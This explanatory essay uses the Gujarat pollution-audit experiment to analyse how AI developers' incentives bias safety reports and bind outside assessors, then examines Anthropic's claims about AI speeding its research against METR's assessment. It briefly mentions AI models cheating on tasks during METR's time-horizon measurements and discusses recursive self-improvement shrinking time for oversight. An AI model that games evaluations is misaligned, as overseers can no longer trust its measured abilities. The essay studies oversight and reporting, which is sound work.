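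Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plants chose the auditors and negotiated the fees. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

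Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them on new terms for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 on the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
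- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically within ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants on the old terms, whose auditors had not expected their readings to be checked. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants.

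| | Old terms | Difference under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.21 lower, a fall of about 70% |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | 3 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Average pollution in the final survey, in standard deviations | 0.08 above the reference level | 0.21 lower |

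Auditors on the old terms tended to report false readings just below the legal limit. For airborne dust and soot, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. The engineers found that 59 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

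More truthful audits also led to less pollution, although the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants audited on the old terms raised that group's average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference between the groups fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

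### What the experiment could separate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the repeated readings or the new fee, which was nearly double the old average. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant if there had been no repeated readings, and plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor if auditors had not been assigned at random.

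The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The jump suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the bonus was not randomly assigned, so anything else that changed for these auditors at the same time could also have caused the jump.

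Duflo and colleagues could rule out that the new terms had simply attracted more honest auditors, because 15 audit firms worked for plants in both groups in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked on the new terms. An auditor's good reputation is therefore weak protection against false reporting when the terms are bad, and a false report does not prove that its author would be dishonest under better terms.

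This result should broadly apply to AI assessors, but some details would need to change. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument a few days later, but a more skilled second team of attackers may break a safeguard that the first team could not. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could then penalise whichever assessor found the better attack, so rewarding findings that others can reproduce would make more sense. Honest assessors also need good tests, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it was very difficult to make results informative outside the settings that testers had tried.

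Random assignment would also be harder, because only a handful of specialised organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI developer.

### Which way a developer's reports lean

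A polluting plant always wants a low reading. An AI developer's preference depends on the claim and on who will read it.

Developers' incentives all favour overstating how well their safeguards work, so an analyst should expect developers to do this. A filter that appears to work, for example, reassures customers and regulators and removes a reason to delay a release.

A developer can have reasons both to understate and to overstate a model's capabilities. Its safety framework may require expensive security or a delay once a model has a dangerous capability, which gives the developer a reason to conclude that the model lacks it. But the same capability may be a selling point to customers and investors. A system card may therefore understate a capability that a product launch exaggerates, and the analyst has to correct the two statements in opposite directions.

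| Claim | Readers with most influence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard works | Customers and regulators | Overstates the safeguard |
| A model is below a danger threshold | Regulators and assessors | Understates the capability |
| A model can do valuable work | Customers and investors | Overstates the capability |
| An incident was minor | Regulators and the public | Understates the harm |

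Incentives can shape a report without anyone lying. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely with how METR scored cheating, and a company could defend either the lowest or the highest figure, depending on its readers.

One way to detect this is to compare what a developer has told different audiences about the same ability. Suppose a system card says a model gives trained biologists little help, while a sales presentation says the same model does a week of a biologist's work in a day. Both claims could be true if they refer to different tasks, but the developer should be able to say which tasks each one covers.

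Another way is to look for results that cluster just on the safe side of a threshold, as the dust readings did in Gujarat. A cluster alone would not prove much, because a developer might have kept its models just below the threshold. Duflo and colleagues considered whether the plants had done the same, and could rule it out only because they had the engineers' readings. An analyst would likewise need outside tests, as well as numerical thresholds and results from many models.

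An analyst infers these leanings from motives, and some motives create the opposite bias. A company that wants strict laws for its competitors may exaggerate the dangers of AI, and a cautious safety team may deliberately overestimate risk. The likely direction of bias helps an analyst decide which evidence to request first, but not how much to discount a claim.

### What ties assessors to developers

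Developers generally choose their own assessors. A company can pass over a strict assessor without leaving a record, and other assessors may notice who gets the work. Plants in Gujarat could also choose their auditors, which gave auditors there a reason to become known for leniency.

Money is the most familiar tie between assessors and developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessors generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. An assessor that refuses fees still depends partly on the developer if it accepts free computing or free use of a model, since both are worth money. A developer that supplies them can also decide how long the tests run, which affects the results.

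Even an assessor that takes no money from a developer will want access to the developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may create pressure to avoid conclusions that could end the relationship. They infer this from incentives and have not measured the effect, but the pressure is probably stronger than it was in Gujarat, where an audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year and losing one client would have cost it little.

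Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 about stopping assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This proposal would help protect trade secrets, but it would also make assessors more dependent on the developer they assess, because they could work at only one at a time.

Employees may also risk losing their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside assessors. OpenAI disputes their account, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

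### Who controls what assessors publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both support independent publication in principle. Their positions in the autumn of 2026 differed mainly in the exceptions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public position in September | Assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control" | Assessors should have "editorial independence" |
| What two unnamed people said it was seeking on 5 October | Strict editorial control | Strict editorial control |
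| What it told Reuters | Assessors it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it may comment on and approve reports by new firms | It does not seek approval over full texts, but removes confidential information and lets assessors disclose major redactions |

Anthropic told Reuters that the account of its negotiating position did not accurately describe all of its discussions. One person familiar with the talks said they had moved on by 8 October. The unnamed sources are therefore reasonable evidence of what the companies wanted at one point, but poor evidence of what they later agreed.

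The companies' own answers are more useful because each includes an admission. Anthropic keeps a right of approval over new firms, which most need its goodwill. A new firm that hopes to join the trusted group has a good reason to make its first report easy to approve. When Anthropic announced that its first embedded assessor would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

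OpenAI's position sounds narrower, but its scope depends largely on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that let a developer stop an assessor from publishing confidential information, and a person familiar with past dealings said that trade secrets could overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. OpenAI's terms with METR and Transluce both gave it a say over confidential material.

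### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues compare developer-paid assessment to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when they think competition for clients encouraged auditors to approve whatever they saw. They list several other ways to fund assessment, each of which would weaken the assessor's tie to the developer but have its own problems.

| Who pays | Why reports might be more accurate | What could still go wrong |
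|---|---|---|
| Insurers | An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money | Its losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to study larger disasters |
| A fund run by a regulator | The assessor's income does not depend on the developer | The regulator may lack the expertise to choose good assessors |
| Business customers in sensitive fields | They suffer when a product fails | They have less reason to pay for checks on the developer's internal tests |
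| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the fee | An industry body that distributes the money may favour lenient assessors |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence. The Gujarat reform most resembles the regulator's fund. It cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. Those figures depend on strong assumptions and are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that independent payment need not be expensive compared with the harm it prevents.

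Even if a fund pays for the assessment, developers could still influence the result if they chose the assessor. Brundage and colleagues also call for public disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable assessor.

### What the law changes

Laws can penalise false reports or make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. Most of the rules that apply to AI developers penalise false reports.

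California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have created a state board to oversee advanced models, according to *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed. That bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. That is at most 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue, so they may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

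The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it gives developers a reason to check their claims but would seldom punish honest mistakes like those in the July incidents. It may also encourage vagueness, because a prosecutor can disprove "99 per cent" much more easily than "robust". Brundage and colleagues found that developers' claims about safeguards were already often too vague to verify.

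SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. These protected channels do not include outside assessors, so an employee who takes a concern to an embedded assessor may have less protection than one who takes it to the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets the state sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require audits from 2028. But requiring an audit does not make the auditor independent. Gujarat's plants were also required to have audits when they were buying false readings.

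California has also considered regulating the auditors themselves. As described in 2025 by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 before carrying out certain audits, and to follow accepted industry practice. The agency would publish information about each auditor and keep any reports of misconduct. Auditors would give their reports to the companies they audited. The Assembly committee's *SB 813* (2026) covers a version of another bill, SB 813, that provided for a state commission on AI safety standards.

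A register of auditors makes it easier to identify a bad auditor, and common standards make it easier to show that an audit was poor. But auditors in Gujarat were already certified and could lose their certification, and nearly three in ten of their readings were still false. The regulator rarely relied on the audits, and nobody repeated the readings until the experiment. A register could have the same weakness if nobody rechecks the auditors' work.

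The European Union's code of practice comes closer to creating steady demand for outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must have independent evaluations, including after a model is on the market, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to be meeting its obligations under the EU's AI Act, which is a real incentive to sign. However, the exception for a shortage of assessors could excuse a developer that does not search hard for one. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

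OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The accord has no legal force. CNBC reports that the push for outside assessment left open who would pay the assessors, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. Until those questions are settled, each signatory can choose its own assessor, negotiate the terms and replace the assessor later.

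## A worked case: Anthropic's statements about AI speeding up its research

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In November, after studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two statements refer to different dates and measure different things, so an analyst has to account for both differences before deciding whether METR's conclusion refutes the August claim.

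The pace of research matters for safety because AI that helps build its successor can shorten the time available for checking each model. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that if AI takes over much of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the one after it. This process, in which AI builds better AI, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

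Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so anyone checking the claim needs the version in force at the time.

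### What Anthropic claimed

The August claim compares Anthropic's research with what the company could do without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrases it that way and adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products.

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

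In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Source | What it compares | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, public version | Research with AI and research without it | Below 2 |
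| Risk report, private version | The same | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Not clear from thezvi's summary | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Recent and earlier progress on benchmarks (standard tests) | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 and from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 |

None of these figures contradicts another outright. "At least 1.5" is still true if the real figure is 1.97. METR says its figure is higher because it used some newer models than the Haiku card did.

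### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

A company's progress may double for several reasons at once, such as better AI tools and more staff. METR's headline figure covers all of them, but the August claim covers only the effect of AI.

METR's best guesses are that progress has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. If both are right, Anthropic without AI would now be working at 1.2 times its earlier pace, so AI makes its research 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be. A reader can therefore accept METR's headline and still believe that AI has not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

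The next table repeats this calculation for METR's low, central and high figures for total progress, and for different shares of the increase due to AI.

| Progress compared with the earlier pace | AI's effect if it caused half the increase | If it caused 80% | If it caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

The table assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. If AI already accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025, its full effect in the central case would rise from 1.67 to exactly 2. The answer to the August report's question therefore depends on AI's earlier contribution, which neither headline figure includes.

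A third claim is that the acceleration lasts. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some scale, and one year a new training method adds another 10. Progress that year is twice the usual rate, but it returns to 10 points the next year. A single good year looks the same whether the company has found a faster way of working or made one useful discovery. The threshold refers to a year's progress, but the fear of recursive self-improvement is about a pace that stays high or keeps rising.

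### What METR was able to see

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 27 person-weeks of work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

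According to the extracts that thezvi quotes, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for internal models, the amounts of computing used in training, staff numbers, measures of how efficient training had become, and the company's spending on AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. It also worked closely with two researchers who, in its view, knew the most at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic refused a few requests because the information was too sensitive.

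The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. These later models make it harder to believe that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and no change in the trend. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that. The unreleased models also account for the difference between the 1.7 in the Haiku card and METR's 1.9.

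METR did not test these models itself. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, so the scores that raised its estimate are Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic seems unlikely to have inflated the scores deliberately, because higher scores would bring it closer to having to take costly precautions, though a company preparing to sell shares to the public may also want to appear to be making fast progress. An honest mistake would be harder to rule out.

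### The benchmark result

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to METR's estimate, which thezvi quotes, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that, on benchmarks, Anthropic seems to have progressed as much in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

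The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, for example, the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

These assumptions matter because ability has no natural unit. Whoever builds an index has to decide how much harder one test is than another. Only the newest models pass the hardest tests, so spacing those tests far apart on the scale makes recent progress look like a great leap, while spacing them closer together makes the same results look ordinary. The raw results can't settle which scale is right, so a ratio such as 1.9 depends partly on the models and partly on the choice of scale.

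Adding models from all developers to the analysis lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would be a reason to distrust the comparison. The first explanation favours a figure nearer 1.4, and the second a figure nearer 1.9.

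The baseline is another weakness, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 per cent faster than its pace in those months, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also includes only tasks whose answers are easy to check. Much research work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, is harder to check, and Infobae notes METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement for this reason.

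METR's overall estimate of about 2 takes other evidence into account, much of it private. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, a range it set by judgement rather than by formula. The team also disagreed, so "about twice" is what most of them believed.

### How much of the change AI caused

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI largely by ruling out other causes. It was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster than before. Compute had also grown every year in the earlier period, so continued growth at the same rate could not explain faster progress.

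Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough was harder to dismiss as an explanation. According to Rodriguez, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Its figure of about 80 per cent applies to October 2026, so AI's share was probably smaller in July, when Anthropic had the models that the August report covered.

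The interviews partly support this account. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, although they were much closer to the work than any outsider.

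The 80 per cent is the least secure of METR's main figures. It rests on an argument by elimination, which can fail if it overlooks a cause. Several of the causes considered also changed at the same time, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to separate their effects. METR called its judgement substantially uncertain, and because Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning, readers can't examine how METR weighed hiring against AI. The public evidence supports little more than the claim that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

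METR also looked for obstacles that might soon slow Anthropic down, such as shortages of data or computing power, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. This finding bears on whether the acceleration will last, but METR could have missed an obstacle. It says it is not confident in the finding because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

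### Why staff put their own speed-up at 12 times

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls, which they answered by clicking on emoji. On average, those using the most capable internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff said a few months earlier about Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a person's own productivity is different from the pace of a whole company.

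A simple calculation shows how large that difference can be. Suppose that a research project consists partly of work that AI makes 12 times faster, such as writing code, and partly of work that it doesn't speed up at all, such as waiting for a model to train. If *s* is the share of the original time that went on the faster work, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/12)

If the faster work took up 55 per cent of the time, the whole project would go twice as fast, so the staff could be right about their own work and METR right about the company. With a share of 30 per cent, the overall speed-up would be 1.4 times, and with 80 per cent it would be 3.75 times. The polls are therefore compatible with a wide range of answers to METR's question, even if everyone replied accurately.

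By the same formula, the doubling in the polls implies a much smaller gain for the whole project. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work, going from 6 times to 12 times on that work raises the overall speed only from about 1.8 to 2 times the original, because the part that AI doesn't speed up already takes most of the remaining time.

Researchers who can try more ideas may try worse ones, and experiments that nobody would have bothered with a year ago add less to progress than those that researchers would have run anyway. Someone who completes 12 of these extra experiments in the time one would have taken may feel 12 times as productive without being nearly that much more useful. But faster coding may also let a team redesign its work to spend less time waiting, which the formula doesn't allow for.

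METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and objected that its survey had too few people, badly framed questions and answers that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic was using the survey to support its case that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of other evidence. METR was just as sceptical of polls pointing the other way, which is a modest reason to trust its judgement on the evidence that readers can't see.

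### Whether the August report understated the acceleration

METR's second publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), directly addresses the August claim. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

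METR supported this criticism with a number from the private report. Brinsa reports that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about this. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true of a speedup of 1.2, when the precautions might have been years away. In the private version, the company thought its estimate was probably too high, so it must have thought the chance that the speedup had passed 2 was somewhat less than half. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the chance was near zero. The sentence misled readers by leaving out how close the company was to a factor of 2 and how unsure it was.

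If Anthropic had published the full private passage, readers would also have seen its view that the estimate was more likely too high, which supports the public claim. Anthropic also showed METR the private version, knowing that METR would compare the two, which a company determined to hide the discrepancy is unlikely to have done. The understatement may have come from the form of the question, because a question about a threshold at 2 can be answered with just "above" or "below". Even so, the error is in the direction that an analyst should expect from a developer reporting on a danger threshold.

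Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review, writing later that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Her remark, which thezvi quotes, is her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. She also had data up to October, whereas METR's more cautious "plausible" referred to the July models. Her view therefore doesn't prove that the August report was false when Anthropic published it.

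### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say where its findings depended on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

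METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Someone who wants to argue that the true figure is 1.4, or that hiring explains more than METR allows, can't check the data that might support their argument.

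Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

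The second reason is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to double the pace of AI research, publishing the details could help others do the same. But both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic hid for safety and how much for profit. The safety argument also applies mainly to publication, and gives no reason to withhold the full report from a second assessor or a government that is bound to keep it secret. thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for the report and subpoena it if necessary.

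An analyst has little need here to calculate what the withholding of evidence implies, because METR has read the redacted passages and described how they affected its conclusions. Its published conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic. The redactions are a reason to be less certain about the size and causes of the acceleration, but they don't suggest that METR found something worse and could not report it.

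McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. It is unclear whether it had done so by early December, though it had said more on the subject by then. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), from 24 November, lists a TechCrunch headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to AI that builds itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a second essay on slowing AI development, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither the warning nor the essay substitutes for a stated position on the threshold, backed by figures.

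### What an outside reader can conclude

The firmest conclusion is that Anthropic's models improved faster on easily checked tasks in the year to October 2026 than they had before. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates of the speed-up was above 1. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

The size of the increase is much less certain. A reader who needs one number can use 2, but anyone making plans should check whether they would still work at 1.3 and 3. News reports and commentators widely repeated METR's figure in November, but they all relied on the same assessment, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

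AI more likely than not caused most of the increase by October, though the main evidence for this is METR's statement. It is unclear whether AI alone had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research by July, or even by October. The August report was too reassuring, but the public evidence doesn't show that its claim was false.

The models that Anthropic releases in 2027 will provide a better test, and outsiders will be able to measure them with their own benchmarks. If the acceleration is lasting, these models should continue the steeper trend. If there was only a one-time jump, the gains should fall back towards the earlier rate.

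Anthropic's precautions should not wait for that test. METR's two findings about the July models, that the risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The central estimate is so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that another decimal place would be of little use. Outsiders would learn more by asking whether Anthropic has made its models harder to steal and extended its monitoring as planned. Both are claims about what the company does, which an assessor with the right access could check without knowing whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1.
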